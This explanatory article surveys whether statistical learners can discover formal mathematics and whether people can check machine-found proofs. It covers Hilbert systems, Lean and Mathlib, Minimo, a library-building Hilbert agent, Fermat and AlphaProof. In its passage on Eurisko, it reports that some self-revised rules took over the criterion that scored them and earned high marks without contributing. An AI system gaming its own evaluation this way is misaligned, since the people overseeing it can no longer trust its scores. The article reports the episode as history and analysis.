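# Can statistical learners discover formal mathematics, and can people check machine-invented formal results?

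## What is a formal proof, and what might people have to give a learner before it can find one?

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an artificial language, where each statement is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The language, axioms and rules make up a formal system, and they are exact enough for a program to check whether the system allows each step. Mathematicians rarely write formal proofs. They usually write natural-language proofs, which leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in.

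Formal proofs matter more than they used to because machines now write mathematics. These machines are statistical learners, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting data or from trial and reward rather than from rules written by a programmer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released roughly 17 million lines of computer code instead of a conventional proof, which would have been too long for any person to check. How much such a system relies on the mathematics people gave it, and what people can do to check its output, depend on what goes into a formal proof.

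### A complete system and a complete proof

Propositional logic is the logic of whole statements joined by "if", "not", "and" and "or". One of the standard ways to formalise it is a Hilbert system, after the mathematician David Hilbert. The version that Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, use has only two symbols besides letters and brackets: an arrow for "if … then", and ⊥ for falsity. Everything else is abbreviation. "Not A", or ¬A, is short for A → ⊥, and "A and B" is short for (A → (B → ⊥)) → ⊥. There are three axioms:

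- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The letters stand for any formulas, so each axiom is a pattern with infinitely many instances. Ax1 allows an extra condition in front of something already true, Ax2 distributes one implication over another, and Ax3 is contraposition. The single rule, modus ponens, lets anyone who has X and X → Y write down Y.

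That is the whole system. Here is a proof in it that A implies A:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → (A → A) | Ax1, with A for B |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | Ax1, with A → A for B |
| 3 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | Ax2, with A → A for B and A for C |
| 4 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | modus ponens on lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A → A | modus ponens on lines 1 and 4 |

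Line 3 has the form X → Y, where X is line 2, so modus ponens gives Y, which is line 4. Line 4 has the same form, with line 1 as its X, so modus ponens gives A → A. This is a standard classroom proof. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem idALT*, an entry in a machine-checked database, identifies it as the same, step for step, as the proofs in at least four logic textbooks.

The proof takes five lines, even though its conclusion is obvious. *Hilbert Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, describes such systems as "Easy to define, hard to use." The awkward step is substituting A → A for B in lines 2 and 3. The proof depends on making the intermediate formulas longer than the conclusion, but nothing in the conclusion suggests doing so.

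The same theorem is trivial to prove in other logics. Shapiro (2005), in *Proofs of A ⇒ A*, compares the five-line proof with one in natural deduction, a style that permits temporary assumptions. The steps there are to assume A, repeat A, and conclude that A implies A. So some of the difficulty of finding a proof comes from the logic someone chose beforehand, and a learner that starts with a convenient logic has already had help.

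### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

People who formalise serious mathematics use a proof assistant rather than a bare Hilbert system. They write definitions, theorem statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks them as they work. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, distinguishes a proof assistant from an automated prover, which would produce the proof from the statement alone.

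Lean, the proof assistant used for most recent machine-found proofs, is also a programming language, with one syntax for programs, statements and proofs. It is not an AI system (Rothgang, *Introduction to Mathlib*, 2026), though people build AI provers on top of it. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of A → A is therefore a function that returns whatever it receives, and the five-line proof shrinks to a few characters.

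The kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that accepts or rejects the finished proof. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes everything else in the Lean proof assistant as "untrusted search". The kernel checks the proof the same way whether a person, a hand-written routine or a language model did the searching.

Mathlib is the library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community maintains. Freer and Subramanian counted about 266,000 theorems in it in March 2026, and in August Rothgang reported 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. A user can cite any of these theorems without knowing its proof. But teams that formalise research mathematics often have to build missing parts of the library before they can even state their theorem.

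### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

To check the proof of A → A, a program goes down the table comparing shapes. It checks whether each line fits one of the three patterns and, if not, whether the two lines it cites have the form X and X → Y. The work grows roughly with the length of the proof and stays manageable at very large scale. On Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which compares independent checkers, the fastest accepted the complete Mathlib, 112 million lines in export form, in 63 seconds.

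Finding the proof means choosing a sequence of moves. In the set-up of Ota and colleagues, each step allows four moves: write down one of the three axioms, or apply modus ponens, with the machine working out what the letters must stand for. That makes 1,024 possible sequences of five moves and more than a trillion of twenty. Most are illegal or useless, but a searcher without guidance has to try them to find out.

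Logicians have proved that the system is sound, meaning that it derives only valid formulas, and complete, meaning that it derives all of them. Every valid formula therefore has a proof. A truth table can settle whether a formula is valid, but with 30 letters the table has over a billion rows. The general problem is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as formulas grow. Ota and colleagues add that a valid formula need not have a short proof, in which case checking the proof would be slow too. In systems rich enough to express arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

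Programmers wrote proof-search procedures by hand long before learners searched for proofs. For example, xamidi's open-source tool *pmGenerator* exhaustively enumerates proofs in Hilbert systems and keeps a shortest one for each result, limited only by computing power. Its author fixed the search procedure in advance, so it does not get better at choosing where to look next as it finds more proofs.

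A statistical learner improves with training. In the simplest arrangement, a network takes in the goal and the proof so far and assigns a probability to each possible move. When a run of moves ends in a proof, training adjusts the network so that those moves become more likely in similar positions. The examples may come from human proofs or from the learner's own successes. The network can still find proofs when most of its attempts are wrong, because the kernel rejects the bad ones with little computation. Asterisk compares this to Go, where a program can play against itself indefinitely because the rules determine who won. Proofs can also be checked automatically, but mathematics offers a far larger space to explore.

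The two kinds of prover are combined in practice. Lean comes with tactics, which are hand-written programs that search for routine steps. A learner that works in Lean can call these tactics, and when it does, only part of the resulting proof comes from learning.

### Six things people may supply

"Without human help" can mean very different things, so it is worth being exact about the help. Before a learner starts, people may supply any of the following, in order from least to most human mathematics:

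1. The logic and a checker: a formal language, its inference rules, and a program that accepts or rejects proofs.
2. The axioms. In the Hilbert system three patterns carry nearly all the content. Lean builds most of its logic into the rules and needs only three standard axioms on top, so the border between this item and the one before it moves from system to system.
3. The definitions, which fix what a prime number or a continuous function is. Lean's integers, for instance, can be pairs of natural numbers, where (a, b) and (c, d) count as the same integer if a + d = b + c.
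4. The problems: statements to prove, without their proofs. They range from school exercises to open questions, and Lean users keep a public repository of formalised conjectures.
5. Finished proofs, formal or in natural language, which a learner can imitate or cite as lemmas (results that serve as steps towards other results).
6. Text about mathematics: textbooks, papers, lecture notes, discussions, code. It contains much of the rest in informal dress, along with motives, analogies and opinions about what matters.

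A large language model trained on the internet and working in Lean with Mathlib has received all six. The agent that Ota and colleagues built received only the logic and the axioms, and saw human-written problems only when they tested it. Most systems fall between these two, and they don't have to receive the items in order. For example, a learner may get problems but no proofs, or text but no checker.

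The list leaves out the learning algorithm, which people also write. If the algorithm has a rule for choosing which theorems to keep and reuse, that rule can bring in human judgement even when the learner is given no library theorems, so a learner described as "axioms only" may still depend on other human choices.

### Proving, choosing and inventing

Claims that a machine has done original mathematics often run together three achievements that need different evidence.

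Proving a given statement has the clearest test, since the kernel either accepts the proof or does not. The Riemann Hypothesis is an example of such a statement. Riemann posed it in 1859, and mathematicians had settled what it meant long before any machine worked on it. People therefore supplied the target, however many new ideas the 17 million lines contain.

Choosing a statement worth proving is a separate skill, because true statements are easy to generate. Once A → A is a theorem, so is (A → B) → (A → B), and the substitutions can continue forever. The checker accepts all of these theorems but cannot rank them. In Asterisk, Marblestone calls the missing ability "taste" and describes AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that an interesting conjecture may be one that compresses a great deal of mathematical knowledge into a short statement. Choosing does not strictly require a learner.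 Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures*, uses hand-written methods to generate theorems from axioms without a given goal, aiming for results that have mathematical value or are useful as lemmas. But someone still has to define value, and doing so is part of the choice.

Inventing the concepts in which a statement is expressed is harder to assess. Even in propositional logic, without the abbreviation "A if and only if B", one has to write ((A → B) → ((B → A) → ⊥)) → ⊥, which means the same thing but which hardly anyone can take in at a glance. Such a definition changes which statements are short enough to think of and which proofs are short enough to find, though it doesn't make anything new provable. No kernel can certify that a definition was a good idea, so the evidence has to come from what the definition later makes possible.

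### Two questions

Experiments can partly answer whether a statistical learner can discover formal mathematics, and how many of the six things people can withhold before it fails. The question of whether people can check formal results that a machine has invented is partly about people, and it has no single answer, because what they must check depends on which of the six things the machine made for itself.

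If people supply the logic, axioms, definitions and problem, and the machine finds only the proof, then someone who cannot follow any of the proof can still run the checker and read the statement. This is roughly what happened with the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof" within about a day. They could certify the statement because people already knew what it should be. It would not have mattered for correctness if the machine had been given no human proofs or other human text, though its arguments might then have been much stranger to read.

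If the machine also chose the problem, the theorem is no less true, but someone has to decide whether it is worth having. Machine-made definitions pose a more serious problem. Freer and Subramanian warn that a subtly wrong definition can allow a valid proof of a meaningless theorem, and that no kernel can detect this. For example, if no number fits a machine's definition of "prime", the machine can prove that every prime is even. New axioms add another risk, because a contradictory set makes every statement provable, and the checker will accept the proofs. If the machine also designed the logic and wrote the checker, the checker's acceptance of a proof is worth nothing to people until they understand how the checker works.

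## What have learners found when they were given only axioms?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to build programs that discover mathematics on their own. In the 2020s, several groups have tried this with statistical learners that see no human proofs. These learners discover theorems and improve by training on their own discoveries. So far the theorems are elementary, and every system depends on more human choices than phrases such as "from scratch" suggest.

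### AM and its programming language

The best-known early attempt is the Automated Mathematician (AM), which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s. AM was not a statistical learner. It stored concepts as small Lisp programs, altered them, and followed hand-written rules of thumb to decide which results deserved more attention. As Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) recount in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, AM arrived at the definition of prime numbers and the conjecture that every number factorises into primes in only one way. It judged its conjectures by its rules and by examples, and did not try to prove them.

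*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) repeats a later criticism of this success, that in AM's encoding, random changes to a program often produced a meaningful mathematical object. For example, a Lisp program that tests whether two lists are equal goes through them in step and compares the items. If the comparison is deleted, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the concept of number. Some of the mathematics AM found was therefore already in the language Lenat had chosen.

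The same suspicion applies to any system said to start from nothing. Researchers can test this by removing parts of the supplied structure and seeing what the system can still do.

### Minimo: a network that sets its own problems

Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, a small neural network of the type used in language models, with about 8.45 million adjustable numbers that start at random values. People give Minimo the axioms of one domain, written in a formal language called Peano. The same network then writes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs.

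An untrained network produces random characters, which almost never form a mathematical statement, so Minimo restricts what the network can write. Every expression in Peano has a type, such as "natural number" or "proposition", and a conjecture is any expression of type "proposition". As the network writes, a hand-written procedure determines which continuations could still lead to such an expression, and the network chooses among them. If the statement so far reads "0 + ", a number has to come next, so the procedure permits "0" or the beginning of "the successor of …" and blocks an equals sign. Even the untrained network therefore writes grammatical conjectures, and Minimo discards fewer than 10% of its attempts for running too long. Many of the conjectures are false; an early one might be 2 + 1 = 0.

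Minimo then searches for a proof of each conjecture. It builds a tree of partial proofs, expanding it up to 1,000 times, and uses its network to estimate which moves are promising and which positions are likely to lead to a proof.

Poesia and colleagues wanted conjectures that are hard for the current network but still provable. They measure a proof's difficulty by multiplying the probabilities that the network gives to its moves, with a lower product meaning a harder proof. A proof whose three moves have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores about 0.65, so it is much easier than one with 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which scores 0.006. Minimo labels a statement "hard" if its proof is among the least likely 10% in the batch, "trivial" if it is among the most likely 50%, and "easy" otherwise. The network trains on the labeled statements, and in the next round Minimo prompts it to generate hard ones.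 Because the network also gets better at proving, new statements must be harder to receive the "hard" label.

Minimo can prove only 10 to 20% of its first conjectures, but it also learns from failed searches. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3 from the axioms. Minimo then keeps only the steps needed to reach 2 + 1 = 3 and trains on them as if that had been the goal. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, can yield hundreds of true statements from a single search. When Poesia and colleagues switched it off, Minimo settled into proposing easy conjectures. In arithmetic, these mostly stated that 0 = 0 under different combinations of unnecessary assumptions.

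They ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three domains. The proofs of Minimo's own conjectures grew longer in all three:

| Domain | Average steps, first round | Average steps, late in training | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Groups | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

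A learner could produce such growth by getting better only at problems that interest no one else, so Poesia and colleagues also tested Minimo on theorems that people had chosen. These were the propositional theorems in a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Minimo never trained on these theorems, but its success rate on both sets rose as its training progressed.

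The most impressive result is a proof that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1. The axioms only cover adding 1 to the second number, so proving the same rule for the first requires induction on m. Only the final network proved this. Its inductive step takes 12 moves, compared with seven in a human-written proof, and three of the 12 only establish that something equals itself.

Minimo's weakness is that it keeps no library of lemmas. It starts every proof from the axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. Without a library, the easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. In the group domain, Minimo began with statements such as e = e, where e is the identity element. By the last round, the conjecture that needed the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). This conjecture is true but mathematically uninteresting, and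 its proof takes nine steps.

### A learner that keeps its theorems

The agent that Ota and colleagues built does keep a library. It works in the bare Hilbert system and treats a proof as a series of operations on a stack, a pile of formulas in which only the top ones are accessible. An axiom move puts an axiom on top. A modus ponens move takes the top two formulas off, fills in their letters so that the upper one fits X → Y and the lower one fits X, and puts Y back. The proof of A → A then takes five moves:

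| Move | Stack afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| Ax1 | A → (B → A); A → (B → A) |
| Ax2 | A → (B → A); A → (B → A); (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) |
| Modus ponens | A → (B → A); (A → B) → (A → A) |
| Modus ponens | A → A |

Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem and the moves so far are its proof. The agent starts training by making random moves and collecting every theorem it reaches. It then repeatedly draws one of these theorems as a goal and tries to prove it. Most attempts fail, but many reach a different theorem by accident and so, as in Minimo, produce a correct proof of that theorem. The agent adds each such theorem to its goals, and the network trains to repeat the moves that led there when that theorem is the goal.

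After 25 rounds of this, which make up one generation, the agent picks theorems for its library. It applies two tests.

The first is generality. If substituting formulas for letters turns one theorem into another, the agent keeps only the more general of the two. For example, it keeps A → A and discards (A → B) → (A → B).

The second test ranks the survivors by how badly the network does at proving them again. If the agent has drawn a theorem as its goal n times and proved it m times, its estimated chance of success is (m + 1)/(n + 2), as if it had made two extra attempts and succeeded in one. The theorems with the lowest estimates enter the library. For example, a theorem that the agent proved in 4 of 50 attempts gets an estimate of 5/52, or about 10%, while one that it failed to prove in both of two attempts gets 1/4, or 25%. The first has priority even though its raw success rate is higher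 (8% against 0%), because two failures are too little evidence of difficulty.

Each library theorem becomes a new move that puts the whole theorem on the stack, and a fresh network then trains with the larger set of moves. Over six generations the agent added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems, so the final library holds 38.

The library accounts for most of the proofs within the learner's reach. An attempt may last at most seven moves, so a complete proof can use at most four axioms joined by three applications of modus ponens. The first generation therefore has at most 471 different proofs, which a simple program could list in an instant. With 20 library theorems as additional moves, the limit rises to about 1.4 million. The library also makes proofs deeper than their length suggests. A library theorem whose proof used four axioms takes only one move, so a seven-move proof in the second generation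 can stand for as many as 16 uses of the axioms.

By the end, the agent had discovered tens of thousands of theorems. Ota and colleagues checked these against 30 theorems from Kleene's book, which Poesia and colleagues had formalized, and saw that the agent had found nine of them (30%). GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, solved about 23% in the same Hilbert system at its highest reasoning setting. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5 had one attempt per problem while the agent got credit for any theorem it had produced in six generations. Ota and colleagues do not claim that their agent is the better prover. GPT-5's score does show that these proofs are hard to find even for a system trained on a great deal of logic.

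Ota and colleagues also gave the agent's library to language models as lemmas, and the success rates of GPT-4o and the GPT-5 variants rose. In three cases they describe, GPT-5 failed without the lemmas and succeeded with them. This is better evidence of usefulness than a count of theorems, but they compared the library only with having no lemmas, so 38 theorems from a textbook might have helped as much or more. Also, two of the five lemmas used in the three cases, ¬A → (A → B) and (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)), are among Kleene's theorems, so a model that receives them can solve those two problems by citing the answer.

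The other three lemmas are stranger. One is (¬A → ¬(B → (C → B))) → A. Because B → (C → B) is an axiom, its negation is a contradiction, so the lemma amounts to proof by contradiction: if "not A" leads to a contradiction, then A holds. A logician would have written ⊥ for the contradiction, but the agent kept the form that its search had produced.

### Learners with more human help

Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, added a usefulness test called UseFor to Minimo. A theorem counts as useful if later proofs reuse it and if having it makes other proofs more likely. They trained the system in the same three domains as Minimo and report that it produced many useful theorems, measured by how often proofs used them and by a language model's evaluation. Using a language model as a judge is questionable in an experiment about learning without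 human mathematics, because language models are trained on human text.

Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, trained a teacher network to generate problems, then trained a solver network on those problems. The problems involved loop invariants, which people use to prove programs correct. An invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts, stays true after every pass, and implies the desired result at the end. For example, if each pass adds y to x and 1 to y, someone might want to prove x ≥ y. After another pass this becomes x + y ≥ y + 1, which requires x ≥ 1. The condition x ≥ 1 stays true after a pass if y ≥ 0. The invariant therefore consists of x ≥ y, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.

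Laurent and Platzer wrote this style of backward reasoning into the solver by hand and left the individual choices to the network. With ordinary tree search and no learning, their strategy solved all 132 benchmark problems within seconds. To measure what training contributed, they had to turn off the search and let the solver make each choice only once. The trained solver solved 61.5% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for a solver trained on problems from an untrained teacher and 18.4% for random choices. So the learner benefits greatly from good problems, but most of the mathematical insight came from the two people who wrote the strategy.

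*Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* (Gauthier and Urban, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this group. It uses 16,197 problems derived from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each problem is to prove that two programs compute the same sequence. For example, one program adds 1 + 2 + … + x and the other computes (x² + x)/2. Such proofs usually need induction, and the hard part is choosing the statement to prove by induction. In the example, "twice the sum equals x² + x" works.

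Gauthier and Urban began with brute force, which found suitable statements for 2,506 problems. A network then trained on these successes and proposed new statements for every problem, and Z3, a hand-written prover, had 200 milliseconds to complete each proof. The network trained on the shortest solutions, and the cycle repeated for hundreds of rounds over three months. The results were:

| Method | Problems solved, of 16,197 |
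|---|---|
| Three existing provers together, up to 60 seconds each | 2,265 |
| The same kind of provers with hand-written induction heuristics | 5,079 |
| The learning loop | 5,565 |
| Heuristics and learning loop combined | 6,351 |

The learner solved about 500 more problems than the hand-written heuristics did, and it solved 1,272 that they had missed. Some of the gains came suddenly. In one case, the network produced a statement that compares successive terms of a sequence, much as a derivative would. The statement was general because it avoided the particular constants in each problem, and within ten rounds the number of solutions using its pattern rose from one to 31. Nobody had shown it to the network, which makes this one of the clearer cases of a learner finding a reusable mathematical idea. About two-thirds of the problems remained unsolved.

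### How much was left out?

All of these systems needed human input, but what people withheld varied. The table sorts that input into the six kinds (logic and checker, axioms, definitions, problems, proofs, text) and also lists the choices that fall outside them.

| System | Logic, axioms, definitions | Problems for training | Proofs or text | Other human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Starting concepts as Lisp programs; no proof system | None | None | Rules of thumb for interest; an encoding rich in mathematics |
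| Minimo | All three | None | None | The filter for grammatical statements; the rule that hard means good; hints on how to use each axiom |
| Ota and colleagues | Logic and three axioms, no definitions | None | None | The two library tests; the limit of seven moves |
| UseFor | All three | None | Text, through the language model that judged the results | The two tests of usefulness |
| Laurent and Platzer | All three | Machine-made, from a human template | None | Expert strategies for both teacher and solver |
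| Gauthier and Urban | All three, with a strong prover | Machine-written programs for sequences that people had catalogued | None | A grammar for induction statements; filters for the brute-force stage |

The system of Ota and colleagues comes closest to "axioms only". Minimo received noticeably more than axioms. Its propositional logic has separate rules for introducing and removing each connective, which makes proofs much easier to find than in a Hilbert system, so we can infer little from its results on Kleene's theorems about how it would have done on the same theorems in the setting of Ota and colleagues. Each axiom also came with an annotation specifying whether the search should use it forwards, to derive new facts, or backwards, to break up a goal. The groups in Minimo are all commutative, because Poesia and colleagues included a·b = b·a among the axioms.

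The criticism of AM applies most strongly to Laurent and Platzer's work, since their strategy solves everything without a learner. It hardly applies to the other learners' proofs. A formal system's axioms in some sense contain all its theorems, but they offer no shortcut to the useful ones, and Minimo's collapse without hindsight relabelling shows that learning contributed to its results.

These experiments show that a learner can improve at proving elementary theorems without human proofs or human problems. People still decided what counted as improvement: difficulty in Minimo, generality and difficulty in the Hilbert system, and reuse in UseFor. This human input takes few lines of code, but it determines which theorems the learner looks for.

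### Too many true statements

Choosing which conjectures to pursue becomes more important as the domain grows, because almost all theorems are pointless and the rules of mathematics offer no reward for picking a good conjecture. Poesia and colleagues regard this as the main difference between mathematics and the games that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered by playing against itself.

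Random sampling fails because trivial true statements are the easiest to generate. Laurent and Platzer considered generating random programs with random invariants and discarding the invalid ones. They concluded that the invariant would not matter in most of the remaining problems, and that interesting problems would almost never occur.

Rewarding difficulty also fails because the conjecturer drifts towards artificially complicated theorems of no fundamental importance. Minimo's nine-step statement about e is a small example. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that pair one large language model as conjecturer with another as prover, which suggests that more computing power alone will not fix it.

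Chen and Li's remedy is an algorithm that pushes the conjecturer to produce more diverse theorems. They represent theorems as points in a network, with links between those of similar meaning, and the algorithm encourages the conjecturer to spread its theorems across that network. Their work is theoretical and rests on assumptions about how the prover and conjecturer behave. More diversity would stop a learner from elaborating one formula forever, but it would not help the learner find interesting theorems, since every theorem in a varied collection can still be dull.

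Every theorem a learner keeps in its library is another possible move at every later step, so keeping too many slows the search, as does keeping too few. Poesia and colleagues warn that a large library would make it prohibitively slow for Minimo even to list its possible moves. Provers that work with human libraries learn from human proofs which theorems are relevant to which goals. A learner without human proofs would also have to work that out for itself.

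### Can a learner measure what is interesting?

Mathematicians have no agreed definition of an interesting theorem. Some value unexpected connections between distant fields, some value depth and generality, and some value unforeseen applications. The measures built into the systems above can also rank the same theorem differently. For example, once the network can reliably prove A → A, the ranking by Ota and colleagues puts it at the bottom because it would save no effort as a lemma. UseFor could put it near the top if enough later proofs use it.

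Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to learn the measure of interestingness instead of writing it by hand. Their environment, Fermat, lets a program build new definitions and conjectures with 13 fixed rules. One rule turns a relation into the statement that some value satisfies it. Applied to "x times z equals y", it gives "there is a z for which x times z equals y", which means "x divides y". Most sequences of such steps produce nothing interesting, so the program needs a score to choose which concepts to develop further.

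In Fermat, a short computer program computes the score. A language model writes many candidate programs, and each one guides a series of explorations. The best candidates serve as examples for the next batch, and a language model occasionally extracts useful pieces of code for later candidates to share. The resulting programs were better than hand-written ones at finding concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields.

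But "doing best" meant rediscovering concepts from a list of well-known human ones. A measure trained this way learns to favour concepts mathematicians already have, and it is an open question whether it would also rate highly a good concept that nobody has thought of. The language model that writes the candidates was also trained on human mathematics. Fermat therefore makes the measure of interest learnable, but reintroduces human judgement through both the list and the language model.

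*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), a preprint dated 3 November, studies the human judgements directly. It treats the theorems that mathematicians single out in formal libraries and papers as a stand-in for those they find interesting, and finds that these choices can largely be predicted before anyone has used the results. The prediction does about as well as a language model acting as judge, and the two complement each other. Judgements of interest are also largely shared. The study finds no separate weights for subfields such as number theory and geometry, but it does find differences between individual authors and between mathematical practices.

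If this holds up, a machine meant to propose theorems that people will care about has a fairly stable target to learn. The stand-in is limited, since mathematicians single out results partly because other mathematicians already have, and they may ignore a theorem in an unfamiliar style whatever its merits. It also can't help a learner that is supposed to do without human mathematics, because the data consist of human choices.

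The alternative is to let the learner develop its own measure, but the history is discouraging. Eurisko, Lenat's successor to AM, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those that judged what was worth pursuing. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations*, some rules became parasitic. They took over the criterion that scored them and so earned high marks without contributing anything. Tests such as whether a lemma shortens later proofs are harder to cheat, because the proofs have to exist. But a lemma can still pass such a test by helping to prove pointless theorems, so the test is only as good as the learner's choice of theorems to prove.

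### The distance to research mathematics

The domains in these experiments are far from research mathematics. Propositional logic cannot express "every number has a successor", and a truth table can in principle settle any of its statements. The arithmetic that Minimo learned comes from the opening of a game for beginners. Minimo's longest proofs had 11 steps, and the library of Ota and colleagues has 38 theorems, compared with 285,000 in Mathlib. Ota and colleagues name first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", and set theory as future work.

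Definitions are a larger gap between these systems and research mathematicians than size is. Neither Minimo nor the agent of Ota and colleagues can introduce a concept, so both must state every discovery in their starting vocabulary. AM and Fermat do build concepts, but AM used a language that made this easy, and Fermat's reward comes from concepts that people already had. Research mathematicians routinely define something in order to prove a theorem, then change the definition when the proof fails.

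Gauthier and Urban came closest to working on questions that someone might want answered. Some of the equivalences between descriptions of sequences in the catalogue are open conjectures, and their learner found proofs that the standard provers could not. The learner used fixed induction statements in a narrow language, and Z3 did the rest of the proving.

The published experiments are too small to show how far a learner can get from axioms alone. A Minimo run took 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics processor, and Gauthier and Urban used four old ones. A learner with a million times the computing power might get much further from the same axioms, or it might produce a million times as many statements like the one about e.

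## How much do the strongest AI systems for mathematics owe to people?

The learners that started from axioms ran on a few graphics processors. The systems that now prove research theorems have vastly more computing power, but every leading system has learned from human mathematics instead of starting from axioms. The help people added for a particular result ranges from a complete published proof to little more than the statement of the problem.

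The table shows what nine systems or projects received from people, before or during the work.

| System or project | Logic and checker | Axioms | Definitions | Problems | Proofs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (board games) | Rules of the game | Starting position | What counts as a win | None | No human games | None |
| AlphaGeometry | Hand-written deduction engine | Geometric rules in the engine | Points, lines, circles | None for training | None | None |
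| AlphaProof | Lean | Lean's | Mathlib's | About 1 million, which a machine translated | Mathlib's | Text and code |
| STP | Lean or Isabelle | Those of the proof assistant | Those of its library | A starting set, to which STP adds | Those in the starting data | Through its language model |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Claude) | Lean | Lean's | Mathlib's, plus Claude's own | One theorem | The published proof, parts of earlier formalisations | Yes |
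| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Lean, for the finished proof | Lean's | Standard ones | The prize problem and easier relatives | Published work on related equations | Yes, plus a stored copy of the internet |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Lean | Lean's | Standard ones | One conjecture | A 1969 proof of a simpler analogue | Yes |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean, for many results | Lean's | Standard ones | About 4,000 | Those in the training text | Yes |
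| Axiom's libraries | Lean | Lean's | Those in the literature | Known theorems | Published proofs | The literature |

### From board games to olympiad problems

AlphaZero is in the table because later provers borrowed its way of learning. DeepMind built it in 2017 to play chess, Go and Japanese chess, and gave it the rules but no human games. Its network starts with random settings. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who will probably win, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead. The search usually picks better moves than the network alone. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game. A better network makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from.

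A program that learns a game by playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a theorem prover has no opponent, so it needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Much of the work on provers since AlphaZero has gone into finding such problems.

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind presented in January 2024, generates its own training problems. A program draws random points, lines and circles, and a hand-written deduction engine derives every fact it can about the drawing, such as equal angles or parallel lines. The engine then traces each fact back to the parts of the drawing it depends on, which produces a problem and its proof. Some proofs need a point that is not in the problem's statement. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, it helps to mark the midpoint of BC, because the line from A to that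 point splits the triangle into two congruent halves. The engine cannot add such points, so a neural network learns from these proofs to suggest them when the engine gets stuck.

The network trained on about 100 million of these synthetic proofs and no human ones. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the engine without the network solved 14. The engine, which people wrote, therefore accounts for more than half of the score. The method also depends on the fact that, in geometry, a short list of rules yields many facts about any drawing.

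AlphaProof covers more of mathematics and received much more help. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, Nature, November 2025) describes its training. Its network first trained on text and code, then on human proofs from Mathlib. A language model translated about 1 million natural-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then learned by trying to prove or disprove these statements, receiving a reward when Lean verified a proof.

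There are far more statements than problems because the translator wrote many versions of each problem. Some versions change the meaning, which would be a serious fault in a translation people wanted to rely on. It matters less for practice, since Lean can still check the answer to a mistranslated problem. People therefore supplied the problems in a loose sense, and AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself.

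Google DeepMind (2024) entered AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The two systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the competition. Nature Asia (2025) reports that Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

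Like Minimo, the self-play theorem prover in *STP* (2025) writes new problems as it trains. One language model serves as both the conjecturer, which writes variants of known theorems, and the prover, which tries many times to prove them. The conjecturer trains on statements that the prover could barely prove, and the prover trains on its correct proofs.

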